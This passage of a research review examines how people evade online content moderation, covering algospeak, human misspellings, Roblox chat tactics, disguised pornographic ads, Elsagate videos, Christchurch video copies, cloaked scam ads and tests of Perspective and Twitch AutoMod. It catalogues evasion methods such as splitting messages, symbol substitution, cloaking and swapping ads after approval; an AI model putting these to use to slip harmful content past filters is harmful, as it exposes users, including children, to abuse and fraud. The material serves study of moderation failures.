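The 79% figure is not a reliable estimate for Weibo users in general. About 70% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24 and 80% were women. Many found the survey through one researcher's Weibo account, where it set off a heated discussion about censorship. People with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. The researchers had few alternatives, since a Chinese survey site took the questionnaire down after two days and Weibo suspended the accounts of two researchers who shared it.

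### Misspellings collected from real comments

Laboratory tests of filters often use misspellings that a program generates by rule, such as by swapping neighbouring letters. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead collected misspellings that people had written. They searched nine datasets containing 18.3 million texts, including comments from Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites. They chose the datasets for their large amount of offensive language. Their software grouped words that sounded alike and could then pick out those with similar spellings. It found more than 600,000 variants.

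They then checked whether people used the misspellings that three existing programs generated. For five common offensive words, they counted the variants that at least 50 different Reddit commenters had used. These made up 82% of their own collection (266 of 323), 52% of the variants from the most realistic program (126 of 244) and one of the 62 variants from the other two programs combined. In a search of 34 million news comments for variants of more than 3,000 offensive words, the figures were 56% for their collection, 7% for the most realistic program and less than 0.3% for the other two.

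A collection of human misspellings will naturally do well in a search for human misspellings, so the low figures for the programs are more informative. They mean that a filter that handles machine-made misspellings has mostly been shown to work on spellings that hardly anyone uses.

Most of the 600,000 variants came from text that wasn't abusive, and they include altered spellings of ordinary words such as "hilarious", so they can't all be counted as attempts at evasion. People repeat letters for emphasis, hyphenate words to slow the reader down and capitalise part of a word to make a pun. Le and colleagues could not tell from the spelling alone whether a writer had a filter in mind.

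### How a disguise becomes vocabulary

People who disguise their posts settle on shared terms instead of inventing a new spelling each time, because they also want to be understood. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) explains this as a trade-off between modulation (how far the wording departs from normal usage) and understandability (how many people can still follow it). Beyond the paper's Majority Understandable Modulation point, most of the audience can no longer follow most of the conversation.

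Repetition changes the trade-off because a strange term becomes easier to understand once people have seen it often. Suppose 80% of the baking forum's members understand "the lighthouse keeper", while only 10% would understand a new code. Even if the new code always passed the filter, more members would see and understand the old one unless the filter blocked at least 87.5% of the posts containing it. A filter that catches half of them therefore gives people little reason to switch, unless it also penalises their accounts. Tags also stabilise because nobody can find a post by searching for a spelling that only its author knows.

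The vocabulary of coded terms can be fairly small. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* identified 13 types in 1,755 potentially harmful videos. The researchers found coded terms in the captions, on-screen text or speech of 11.05% of the videos, which is a minimum because they could count only the codes they recognised.

### Who uses algospeak, and why

Algospeak is the use of coded words to avoid real or imagined filtering. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) describes it as deliberately shortening, misspelling or replacing particular words in social media posts. A well-known example is "le dollar bean" for "lesbian", which comes from writing the word with a dollar sign.

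The same three researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators in June and July 2022. To find them, they compiled 70 examples of algospeak from news articles and social media, searched TikTok for videos that used them, and contacted 198 of the videos' creators. Those interviewed were aged 19 to 32 and had 14,000 to 554,100 followers. Their videos covered topics including sex education, LGBTQ+ life, books and comedy.

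Most of the creators used coded language because they believed TikTok's filters misclassified permitted videos. A woman who makes educational videos about sexual assault said TikTok had removed one as harassment because it contained the word "harassment". A sex educator had a video with an anatomical diagram removed but saw explicit videos stay up. Several creators thought TikTok gradually learned the codes, especially popular ones that had spread beyond the original community, so they kept having to invent new ones.

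These accounts are good evidence of why people write in code, but much weaker evidence of how TikTok's filters work. The creators could see that a video had disappeared or had few views, but they usually had to guess why. One estimated that algospeak worked 90% of the time, though a creator whose coded video stays online can't know whether the plain word would have caused trouble. Another creator spoke openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others thought they needed a code for it.

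Kendra Calhoun, an anthropology professor who studies the language of TikTok, calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship". In an interview with the University of Illinois, she said that TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts about suicide, race, gender and sexuality, and that this most affects users who are already marginalised in society. Coded language can let them discuss their own health or identity without losing the post.

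The interviews can't show what share of algospeak is harmless, because when recruiting participants, the researchers excluded videos that showed graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism. But algospeak is too common for most of its users to be hiding something forbidden. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

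This makes coded language a poor basis for removing posts. The 11.05% figure from Douyin and Kwai is the share of potentially harmful videos that contain a code. A platform needs the reverse, the share of posts containing a code that are harmful. Suppose that 0.1% of posts break the rules, that 11% of those contain coded terms, and that 1% of permitted posts contain the same terms. Then

P(violation | code) = (0.001 × 0.11) / (0.001 × 0.11 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1%.

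In this example, a coded term makes a violation about eleven times as likely, yet roughly 99 out of 100 posts containing one are permitted. The 1% is an assumption, and some codes are used almost entirely by one harmful community. A platform could reasonably draw a stronger conclusion from such a code if it knew the code and who uses it.

### Chat on Roblox

Researchers who collect old posts usually miss whatever the platform has already deleted. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, largely avoided this problem by recording conversations as they happened. Roblox is a gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children. It checks chat messages before other players see them and replaces blocked words with hash symbols.

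Researchers recorded 336 hours of chat in 2024 and 2025 on public servers for four popular games, each with a setting for ages 9 and over and another for 13 and over. Software converted the recordings into 2,040,839 lines of text from 105,214 users. About 4.3% of the lines contained masked words. In a check against two hours of hand-transcribed video, the software recovered 92% of the messages. The recovered text closely matched the originals, but some apparent misspellings in the corpus may be transcription errors.

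To find harmful messages that Roblox had let through, the team divided the chat into conversations of 50 lines. Two annotators labelled a random sample of 2,000 conversations, and the team used these labels to compare four language models. The best one, gpt-oss-120b, then screened the whole corpus. It labelled 5,208 conversations "absolutely unsafe", and researchers read samples of these until they stopped finding new patterns.

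The table shows how the model classified the harm. One conversation can have several labels. The rows add up to 6,780, not the 7,254 printed in the paper, so the shares here are percentages of 6,780.

| Type of harm | Conversations labelled | Share of labels | Confirmed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 1,425 | 21.0% | 32 of 40 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,350 | 19.9% | 51 of 60 |
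| Grooming | 1,255 | 18.5% | 54 of 80 |
| Sexual content | 1,231 | 18.2% | 39 of 80 |
| Threats and violence | 923 | 13.6% | 49 of 60 |
| Hate speech | 273 | 4.0% | 29 of 40 |
| Self-harm | 192 | 2.8% | 14 of 20 |
| Requests for personal information | 91 | 1.3% | 17 of 20 |
| Moving the conversation to another platform | 40 | 0.6% | 37 of 40 |

Grooming, in which someone builds a child's trust in order to exploit them, ranks third in these counts, although Kaushik and Hasan write that it dominates the harmful behaviour. It is still third after an adjustment for the share of labels that reviewers confirmed, which leaves roughly 850 conversations. That is a worrying number for 336 hours of chat in games popular with children. The estimate is rough because the team designed its review to discover kinds of harm, not to measure how common each one was.

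The model also missed more than one in four unsafe conversations. Its recall was 72.4% in the paper's discussion and 71.43% in the results table. The researchers therefore describe their findings as a lower bound on the amount of unsafe chat. This is fair for the range of harms they found, since nobody reviewed the conversations the model didn't flag. But the totals also depend on the model's precision, which was only about 32%, meaning that 32 of every 100 conversations it flagged in the test were unsafe. If those 32 were 71.43% of all the unsafe ones, the true total was about 45, less than half the number flagged.

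The same correction works for the whole corpus. The test counted every label except "absolutely safe" as a flag, which gives 12,023 flagged conversations. Multiplying by the precision and dividing by the recall gives about 5,400 unsafe conversations, or 15% of those screened. The rate is similar in the hand-labelled sample, where annotators considered 287 of 1,967 English conversations (14.6%) unsafe. Reviewers sampled from a narrower group, which included only "absolutely unsafe" conversations, so that group must have left out at least as large a share of the unsafe conversations as the full set of flags did, and probably a larger one.

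Although 15% of conversations counted as unsafe, the share of unsafe messages was much smaller, because a single line could make a whole conversation count. If each unsafe conversation contained only one such line, those lines would make up about 0.3% of all messages. The standard was also broad, since the instructions to the model treated mild swearing and sharing a username from another platform as "absolutely unsafe".

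To study evasion, the team read 12,612 messages from 94 users who each had at least seven masked messages. It identified six types of tactic: splitting a message across several lines, rewording it, altering the spelling, using code words, replacing letters with symbols, and probing, or trying different versions to see what the filter allows. A filter that judges each message separately can miss meaning that is spread over several lines. The hash symbols also immediately show senders what the filter has caught, much like the test messages in Lowd and Meek's theory. Because the team chose users whose messages Roblox had already filtered repeatedly, its results describe how persistent users adapt, but not how common evasion is among all players.

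Kaushik and Hasan also conclude that a small number of persistent users send most of the harmful messages. The graph they cite counts only messages that Roblox masked, most of which did come from a few users. It leaves out harmful messages that got through, so a user who disguised everything successfully would not appear in it, while a child whose harmless messages the filter kept masking by mistake would look like a persistent offender. The conclusion may well be right, and it would support stricter checks on particular accounts. But a platform that chose those accounts by their masked messages would be most likely to overlook the people who were best at evading its filter.

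## Field studies and incident reports of disguised images and video

In 2018, spammers on the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and microblogging site Sina Weibo advertised pornography apps and websites with explicit pictures that they had blurred, speckled or partly covered. Both platforms prohibited such pictures. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected 4,042,698 images from popular discussions on the two sites and identified 4,353 of these advertisements, about one image in 930.

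### Altered pictures in illicit advertising

An ordinary filter would miss many of these images, so the researchers looked for contact details and enough visible nudity to attract customers, both of which such an advertiser needs. Their software kept only images with text or a QR code, located the people in each one and ran a classifier on those regions separately, so that distortion elsewhere mattered less. It then ran four existing detectors on the flagged images and kept those that at least one detector let through.

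Of the 4,353 images, 35.6% passed all four detectors. Each detector caught between 28.5% and 39.7%. These figures somewhat understate how well the detectors did, because the count left out disguised images that all four caught. If there were 1,000 of those, including them would lower the share that passed all four to about 29%.

Disguise can't explain why some of the images were online. Baidu offers one of the four detectors, and that detector flagged 1,546 of the 4,353 images. Only 958 of the images came from Weibo, so at least 588 of the flagged ones must have been on Baidu's own forums. The researchers were checking new posts continuously, so they may have found some of these images before Baidu removed them. Baidu may also have used a higher threshold on its forums, or not checked every image.

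The researchers tested their software on 250 disguised advertisements and 250 other images from the same platforms. It found 85% of the advertisements, and 91% of its flags were correct, but it wrongly flagged 21 of the other images. At that rate, it would have raised about 340,000 false alarms across the whole collection, yet the reported total was only 4,353 flagged images. Either the other test images were unusually difficult, or people removed a great many mistakes. The researchers call the 4,353 images confirmed and went through them to sort the disguises, so the count is probably sound. But the test is a poor guide to how many disguised images the software missed in the full collection.

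A small number of groups posted most of the images. The researchers grouped images that advertised the same contact or reused the same picture into campaigns, and the three largest campaigns contained 2,458 images. The largest consisted of 1,238 variants of a single picture, so a platform that could recognise that picture despite the alterations would have caught more than a quarter of the collection. Of all the images, 49% had added visual noise, 35% had something covering part of the picture, and about 19% combined at least three kinds of alteration. These shares may mainly reflect the habits of a few spammers.

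By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. The comparison is unfair to Weibo because the researchers finished collecting data on Tieba in mid-July but continued on Weibo until 25 August, which gave Baidu more time to act. Spammers had also hijacked some accounts from ordinary users, and the innocent posting histories of these accounts made account checks less useful.

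Yuan and colleagues also looked for images with changes too small for people to notice, the kind examined in most research on adversarial examples, and found none. To check whether their software would have missed such images, they made 200, and the software caught 196. The finding supports the complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that researchers were studying attacks without showing that anyone used them. The study covers only two platforms in one year, though, and spammers who can get through with crude alterations have no reason to learn subtler ones.

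A smaller search on Twitter found six disguised advertisements among 80,000 images, about one in 13,000. The researchers attribute the difference to China's stricter rules on explicit content. Uploaders don't need to disguise images that a platform permits, so a low rate of disguise may reflect either lenient rules or good filters.

### Words inside pictures

A filter usually has to extract the words from a meme's image before it can classify them. In *Captcha Attack*, Conti, Pajola and Tricomi (2022) categorized the ways Instagram posts could disrupt this process. They compared such posts to captchas, the distorted words that websites ask visitors to read to prove they are human.

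The researchers chose six English or Italian pages and four hashtags related to memes or adult content. They manually examined the latest 100 posts from each page and the latest 1,000 English posts under each hashtag, about 4,600 in total. The table shows their categories and how each category's share of posts varied across the ten sources.

| What may fail | Category | Share of posts, lowest to highest source |
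|---|---|---|
| Extracting the words | Text on a complicated background | 14% to 77% |
| Extracting the words | Distorted text | 0% to 10% |
| Extracting the words | Objects covering part of the text | 0% to 11% |
| Extracting the words | Text on objects in a photographed scene | 0.8% to 9% |
| Extracting the words | Emoji in place of words or sounds | 0% to 23% |
| Extracting the words | Objects shaped like letters | 0% to 0.4% |
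| Interpreting the words | Slang | 1% to 26% |
| Interpreting the words | Digits or symbols in place of letters | 0% to 15% |
| Interpreting the words | Misspellings | 0% to 5.9% |

Conti and colleagues counted any post that might confuse a filter, harmful or not, and this part of their work did not test whether Instagram's filters failed on those posts, so these percentages are not evasion rates. The most common category was text on a complicated background, which is how people ordinarily make memes. The researchers noticed that emoji, substituted symbols, misspellings and covering objects mainly hid swear words or sexual content. Those four categories are more likely to involve deliberate disguise, although a user who half-covers a swear word may only be trying to be polite.

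It is useful to separate extraction failures from interpretation failures because they need different remedies. Better text extraction, for example, doesn't help a classifier that wasn't trained on the slang. The distinction may be less clear for a multimodal model, which can read and interpret a picture in one step.

### Disturbing videos that look like children's cartoons

In 2017, "Elsagate" became a popular Twitter hashtag for YouTube videos that showed familiar cartoon characters in violent, frightening or sexual situations. The name combines Elsa, from the Disney film *Frozen*, with the scandal suffix "-gate". Unlike people who follow a coded hashtag, the children who watched these videos weren't looking for forbidden material. The videos' innocent appearance helped them get past any filters and reach children through searches and recommendations.

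Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, searched YouTube with phrases from a Reddit forum about Elsagate, collected videos from channels its users had named, and followed YouTube's recommendations from there. This gave them 233,337 Elsagate-related videos, to which they added other children's videos, popular videos and a random selection. Three people reviewed each of about 5,000 videos. The researchers dropped the 4% on which all three disagreed, leaving 4,797.

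The reviewers judged 929 of these videos disturbing, meaning they were aimed at children aged one to five but contained something unsuitable for that age. Unsuitable content included graphic nudity and child abuse, but also scary characters and anything else that would earn a film a "parental guidance" rating. YouTube's rules may not have forbidden all of this.

Titles and tags were a poor way to tell disturbing videos from harmless ones. Of the hand-labelled Elsagate-related videos with "Elsa" in the title, 62.5% were disturbing. Blocking the name would have removed many harmless videos, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen a sample with many disturbing ones. Some disturbing videos appeared in YouTube's education category, mostly as nursery rhymes and imitations of popular cartoons.

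The team then trained a classifier on each video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics, such as views and likes, but not on the footage. It chose the correct label out of four 64.0% of the time, and 63.6% of the time with the thumbnail alone. The researchers note that disturbing videos usually have an innocent thumbnail, so the classifier depended heavily on something the uploader could choose in order to mislead. *Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* (2019) instead presented detectors for the video content, developed using 1,396 Elsagate videos and 1,898 harmless ones.

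The accuracy of Papadamou and colleagues' classifier rose to 84.3% when it used only two labels, appropriate and inappropriate, but labelling every video appropriate would have been right 71.9% of the time. The researchers used this version to estimate how common inappropriate videos were, and it flagged 1.05% of the Elsagate-related videos and 0.45% of the other children's videos.

Both figures are probably too low. In a separate test, the researchers simulated a small child who picks a search result and then clicks on ten recommendations at random. The classifier flagged 338 videos, and a manual check found that 84.6% of them, about 286, were disturbing. It passed 176,619 others, and when the researchers checked 300 of these, 1.6%, or about five, were disturbing too. At that rate, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, roughly ten times as many as it caught, though the researchers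 present the error rate as low. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on about five videos, but even at the low end of a 95% confidence interval, about 0.5%, the classifier missed three times as many as it caught.

The same problem affects the study's best-known result, that a child who starts from an innocent search has a 3.5% chance of encountering an inappropriate video within ten recommendations. That figure counts only videos the classifier flagged. If 1.6% of the unflagged videos were disturbing and each click were independent, the chance of encountering at least one of them within ten clicks would be about 15%.

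By May 2019, 20.5% of the disturbing videos were offline, as were 9.65% of the suitable ones. The researchers could not tell whether YouTube or the uploader had removed a video, and the removals among suitable videos suggest that some of the 20.5% were ordinary deletions. But the data also omit any videos that YouTube removed before the researchers collected their sample. The disturbing videos had been on the site for an average of 942 days, so YouTube had had time to find them.

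### Copies of the Christchurch video

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), by Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, gives the company's account. Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. The original video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, but by then at least one viewer had made a copy.

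Facebook's classifiers did not recognise the live broadcast as an attack. Rosen explained that the company had few training examples because such events are rare. He also said that a more sensitive system might flag thousands of harmless video-game streams, and reviewers could then miss the real attack among the false alarms.

Once Facebook had the video, it could look for copies of a known file instead of having to recognise an attack. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, before anyone could see them, and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared on the site. The blocked copies made up about 80% of those it found. The true share blocked must be lower, because these totals leave out copies Facebook had not found.

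Rosen attributed the failures to the number of versions of the video. *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reports that Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and shared them with other companies through a joint database. A core group kept uploading versions edited to defeat the matching system. Many other people defeated it by accident when they filmed a television, recorded a computer screen or passed on a clip that someone else had re-cut, so a failed match doesn't show that the uploader meant to evade the filter.

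Facebook missed 300,000 copies, or about 375 for each version. If it had added each version to its list as soon as the first copy appeared, only about 800 copies would have got through. So either new versions circulated for some time before Facebook catalogued them, or copies within a version still differed too much to match. After the attack, Facebook also tried matching the soundtrack, which could identify some copies whose pictures had changed too much to match.

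Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found copies of the video on Facebook about a year after the attack, although Facebook had by then reported removing 4.5 million pieces of related content. The number of removals and the number of copies still appearing can both be high, since both increase when more people upload the video.

News coverage made the task harder. Television channels and websites broadcast parts of the video, and some users posted it to condemn the violence or raise awareness. Facebook prohibited all of these uses, even excerpts in news reports. The ban suited matching, which doesn't depend on why someone shares a file, but it also led Facebook to remove posts from people who opposed the attacker.

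Rosen says official propaganda from groups such as Islamic State is usually easier to match because mainstream broadcasters don't show it and few people outside a committed following share it. That advantage disappears when extremists present propaganda as a news report, one of the imitations of permitted content that *Yuvion VL* describes. If the imitation contains real news footage, a fingerprint of that footage will also match the broadcaster's own report. Reviewers therefore need to know where the footage came from and who is presenting it, which they may not be able to tell from the picture alone.

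### Advertisements that show reviewers something else

Some scam advertisers keep forbidden material from reaching the filter instead of altering it. In what Meta (2026) calls cloaking, an apparently legitimate advertisement links to a web page that shows one version to the company's review system and another to real users. Even a perfect classifier would pass such an advertisement, because the page it receives is harmless.

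In February 2026, Meta sued a Vietnam-based advertiser over cloaked advertisements that offered heavily discounted goods from well-known brands. According to the company, people who responded gave their card details, never received the goods, and then faced recurring charges. Meta also sent legal warnings to eight former business partners, some of whom had allegedly rented out access to trusted accounts. Meta said new AI tools help it detect cloaking, but did not say how many cloaked advertisements it catches or misses.

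A related trick changes the ad itself after approval. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game*, published shortly before Canada's 2025 election, calls these "chameleon ads" and documents one from Meta's public ad library. Its record contained four images of running shoes and two of well-known Canadian politicians. Although the library marked the ad as active from 14 March, it had run for only 22 hours in total. The researchers concluded that scammers get a harmless version approved, replace it, and may restore it later so that a reviewer who follows up a complaint sees only the harmless version.

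The library entry fits this explanation well, but it doesn't show what Meta's reviewers saw or when. One example can't show how common the practice is, either. Outside researchers have difficulty finding more examples because Meta's library does not keep ordinary commercial ads after the company removes them. The Social Media Lab had to rely on screenshots it had taken before the ads were removed.

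Larger investigations have counted deceptive advertisements without measuring how many used cloaking:

- AI Forensics' *Meta's Failing Ad Moderation* (2025) identified more than 46,000 health advertisements with unapproved drugs or deceptive claims, which Meta had shown to European users over 292 million times. The full report, AI Forensics' *A Pill Hard To Swallow*, adds that advertisers commonly abused an option to display a misleading web address.
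- Reset Tech's *Clickbait Cures* (2026) started with 390 health products and found 350,549 Facebook advertisements and 2,073 Google ones for them, launched between 2023 and 2026. It lists cloaking among the violations on Facebook, along with fake doctors and misused company logos.

The gap between Facebook and Google in the second investigation is hard to interpret. Reset Tech's researchers suggested that Facebook's advertisements may be cheaper and easier to aim at particular groups, according to The New York Times' *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026). But they also found Meta's database easier to search than Google's, so Facebook may look worse partly because its advertisements are easier to find. Google said it takes extensive measures against scams, including suspending accounts. Meta promised to investigate and remove any advertisements that broke its rules, according to The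 Irish Times' *Facebook, Google ‘profited from adverts for illegal medicines’, report claims* (2026).

A platform may also leave up advertisements that its systems have already flagged as suspicious. According to internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025 (article reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*), Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95% certainty of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could continue advertising but were charged more. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff decided that only 23% broke the letter of the company's policies, so better detection of disguise would have made no difference to the other 77%.

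Meta said the documents gave a selective and distorted view, and that the higher charges were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In May 2026, Santa Clara County in California sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly profits from scam advertisements, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026).

### What platforms' published figures can show

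In the same statement that explained why Facebook's AI had missed the Christchurch broadcast, Rosen wrote that AI had enabled the company to "proactively detect the vast majority of the content we remove." Both can be true. A proactive rate is

proactive rate = violations the platform found before a user reported them / all violations it acted on.

The proactive rate doesn't count violations that nobody found. Suppose users post 10,000 forbidden videos. The filter finds 4,950, users report another 50, and the remaining 5,000 stay up. The proactive rate is 4,950/5,000, or 99%, although the platform missed half of the videos. If users then reported 1,000 of the missed videos and the platform removed them, the rate would fall to 82.5%, even though moderation had improved.

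Disguise can keep the rate high because the people who understand a disguised post often want it and have little reason to report it. Young children watching a disturbing cartoon are also unlikely to report it. TikTok's removal figures for early 2026 are similarly limited. They show that software makes about 97% of the removals, but not what share of forbidden videos it finds.

Counts of removals and views are also easy to confuse. Meta told Reuters that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising between January and early November 2025. According to an estimate in one of the internal documents, its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. The first figure counts advertisements and the second counts each time one appeared on a screen, so dividing one by the other would not give the share that Meta catches. In the AI Forensics collection,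 Meta had shown each advertisement about 6,300 times on average, so the two kinds of count can differ by a factor of thousands.

Hutchinson (2026) reports that Reddit has more than 23 million spam views a day and that its updated AI systems prevent about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. Views reflect what users experience more closely than post counts do. To judge whether 23 million is high, readers would need to know Reddit's total daily views and how the company identifies spam that its filters miss.

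Prevalence, the estimated share of views that contained a violation, solves some of these problems. To measure it, the platform has reviewers label a random sample of what users viewed. The sample includes material that the filter passed, so prevalence can reveal failures that a proactive rate does not capture. Meta's estimate for violent and graphic content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 was 20 or 21 in every 10,000 views.

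But reviewers can count only what they recognise. Suppose that 0.20% of views really contain violations, and that reviewers recognise 95% of undisguised violations but only 40% of disguised ones. Leaving aside harmless posts that they label as violations by mistake, the measured prevalence depends on how many uploaders use disguise:

| Share of violating views that are disguised | True prevalence | Measured prevalence |
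|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| Half | 0.20% | 0.135% |
| All | 0.20% | 0.08% |

The recognition rates are invented, but reviewers do underestimate prevalence when they miss disguised items. If a stricter filter led uploaders to disguise everything, the platform could report that prevalence had more than halved while users saw as much forbidden material as before. A real improvement could produce the same fall, so to tell the two apart, the platform would have to measure how often its reviewers recognise disguised items, for example by adding known ones to their samples.

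Cloaking can cause reviewers to miss almost all the harmful material it hides. If they open the link from a sampled advertisement and get the harmless page, they will label the view as harmless however carefully they look. The sample has to preserve what the user saw, including the page behind the link.

Prevalence also gives every view the same weight. On a service with billions of users, the 4,000 views of the original Christchurch video would barely change the estimate, even if reviewers recognised every one.

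## Controlled tests of text moderation

In a controlled test, researchers know in advance which items break the rules, so they can count the disguised violations that platforms' own figures leave out. Tests since 2017 have repeatedly found that many text filters react more to particular words than to what a sentence means. They flag harmless sentences that contain those words and miss hateful ones that don't.

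### Early tests of Perspective

Many of the early tests used Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores how likely a comment is to be "toxic", meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine insulting sentences from the service's own website that scored between 79% and 91%. After they misspelled or broke up the insulting words, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. Negating the insults hardly changed the scores. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%.

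Every disguised insult scored lower than every denial. This shows how closely the score depended on the spelling of a few words, but nine sentences altered by hand can't give a general evasion rate.

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, submitted the same altered sentences and got scores of 38% to 94%, evidently because Jigsaw had improved the service. Yet a different combination of changes brought all nine sentences below 40%, a range Perspective classed as unlikely to be toxic. The service also still gave harmless text high scores. Adding a swear word to "I love you" raised its score from 2% to 77%.

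Most of the paper concerns seven hate speech classifiers from academic research, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The six that sorted text into two classes scored 0.70 to 0.86 on data similar to their training data, but only 0.11 to 0.51 on one another's datasets, even though nobody had disguised the text. Different classifiers did about equally well when trained on the same data, so the choice of training data mattered more than the classifier's design.

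Gröndahl and colleagues then disguised the hateful posts by misspelling words, changing word boundaries and adding innocent words. Spammers had used the last method more than a decade earlier. Against the strongest combination, the classifiers that processed whole words scored almost zero because they could not recognize altered words. The scores of those that processed individual characters fell from 0.75 to just over 0.5.

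*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single overall score with 29 tests, each for one capability. The researchers chose the capabilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful messages, and 11 contain harmless messages that resemble them. The 3,728 messages average about nine words, and annotators agreed almost perfectly on which were hateful.

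Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful messages but only 48.2% of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 76.6%. Because 69% of the messages were hateful, a filter that flagged everything would have been 69% accurate. The table compares Perspective's results on related tests.

| Hateful messages | Correct | Harmless messages | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate that contains swearing | 100% | Ordinary swearing | 98.0% |
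| Slurs as insults | 66.0% | Slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed | 28.4% |
| Dehumanising statements | 98.6% | Objections that quote such statements | 15.6% |
| Negated positive statements | 96.4% | Negated hateful statements | 3.8% |

Perspective distinguished hateful swearing from ordinary swearing, but it almost always flagged sentences that rejected the hateful phrase they contained. SiftNinja, another commercial filter in the test, correctly left 96% of those sentences unflagged, but only because it flagged so few messages overall, including just 9% of the hateful ones.

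Five of the hateful tests used altered spellings. Perspective caught 68% to 89% of the messages in those tests, and over 95% in 11 of the other 13 hateful tests. Simple misspellings still helped messages get through by late 2020, though much less than in 2017. Röttger and colleagues point out that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a filter lacks one particular weakness.

Researchers will be unable to repeat any of these tests on Perspective after 31 December 2026, its last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Comparing old results was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, cites a case in which a later version labelled 49% fewer of the same texts toxic. Differences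 between the results from 2017, 2018 and 2020 may reflect changes to Perspective as well as differences between the tests.

### AutoMod on Twitch

Twitch is a live-streaming platform where viewers comment in a chat beside the video. Its AutoMod tool lets each streamer choose which kinds of message to filter and how strictly. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod on channels that only the researchers could see, so no other users saw the hateful test messages. One automated account posted the messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third was notified of those AutoMod held back.

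The researchers submitted more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, with all the discrimination filters at their strictest setting.

| Dataset | Content | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real comments | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Text written to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written text, mostly without slurs | 7% | 2% |
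| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real posts that express hate indirectly | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so a flag did not indicate whether a message was hateful. On the two datasets of indirect hate, it flagged few harmless messages but missed more than nine in ten hateful ones. Few of those messages were evasion in the strict sense, since their writers had not necessarily reworded them to get past a filter. But someone trying to evade the filter could write in the same way.

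To find out what AutoMod reacted to, Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that it had missed, none of which contained a slur. They replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group, and AutoMod then flagged all 110. This alone doesn't prove that AutoMod ignores meaning, because a slur also makes a message more hateful and a human moderator would be quicker to remove it. A second experiment addresses this problem by testing statements that weren't hateful. The researchers had a language model write educational or empowering statements using 20 sensitive phrases. Twitch's rules allow some sensitive words in an empowering context, yet AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the statements at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest one.

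The researchers deliberately chose phrases likely to trigger false positives, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chat. They do show what happens when people discuss discrimination on a channel with the filter turned on. A streamer could add the phrases to a list of permitted terms, but abusers could then use them too.

The researchers also tested whether the rest of a conversation affects AutoMod's decisions. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when they appeared alone, and the same 35 when 100 harmless messages appeared between them. However, the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, so they would have given a person no reason to change any verdicts either. A better test would use messages whose meaning depends on the lines before them, like the ones Kaushik and Hasan saw Roblox users split across several lines.

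Small changes to spelling or spacing also got phrases past Twitch's AutoMod filter. AutoMod caught all of the researchers' 50 sensitive phrases in their normal form, but only 4% after some kinds of alteration. It recognised nearly every variant of a few of the most offensive words. Twitch seems to have prepared much more thoroughly for disguised versions of those words than for the rest.

In a comparison where AutoMod caught 24% of hateful messages, seven openly available language models given Twitch's guidelines as instructions caught 72% to 86%. Their F1 scores were 0.69 to 0.79, against 0.34 for AutoMod, so they did not achieve this simply by flagging everything. However, live chat needs moderation decisions almost instantly, and running a large model on every message would cost more.

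Twitch's other defences worked better than its text filter. The researchers stayed within the posting rate limits, but Twitch repeatedly banned their automated accounts, and they needed 30 developer accounts to finish the work. They suspect Twitch's fraud protections caused the bans. An ordinary abuser with one account might therefore get fewer attempts than a test of the text filter alone suggests.

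### Five commercial services

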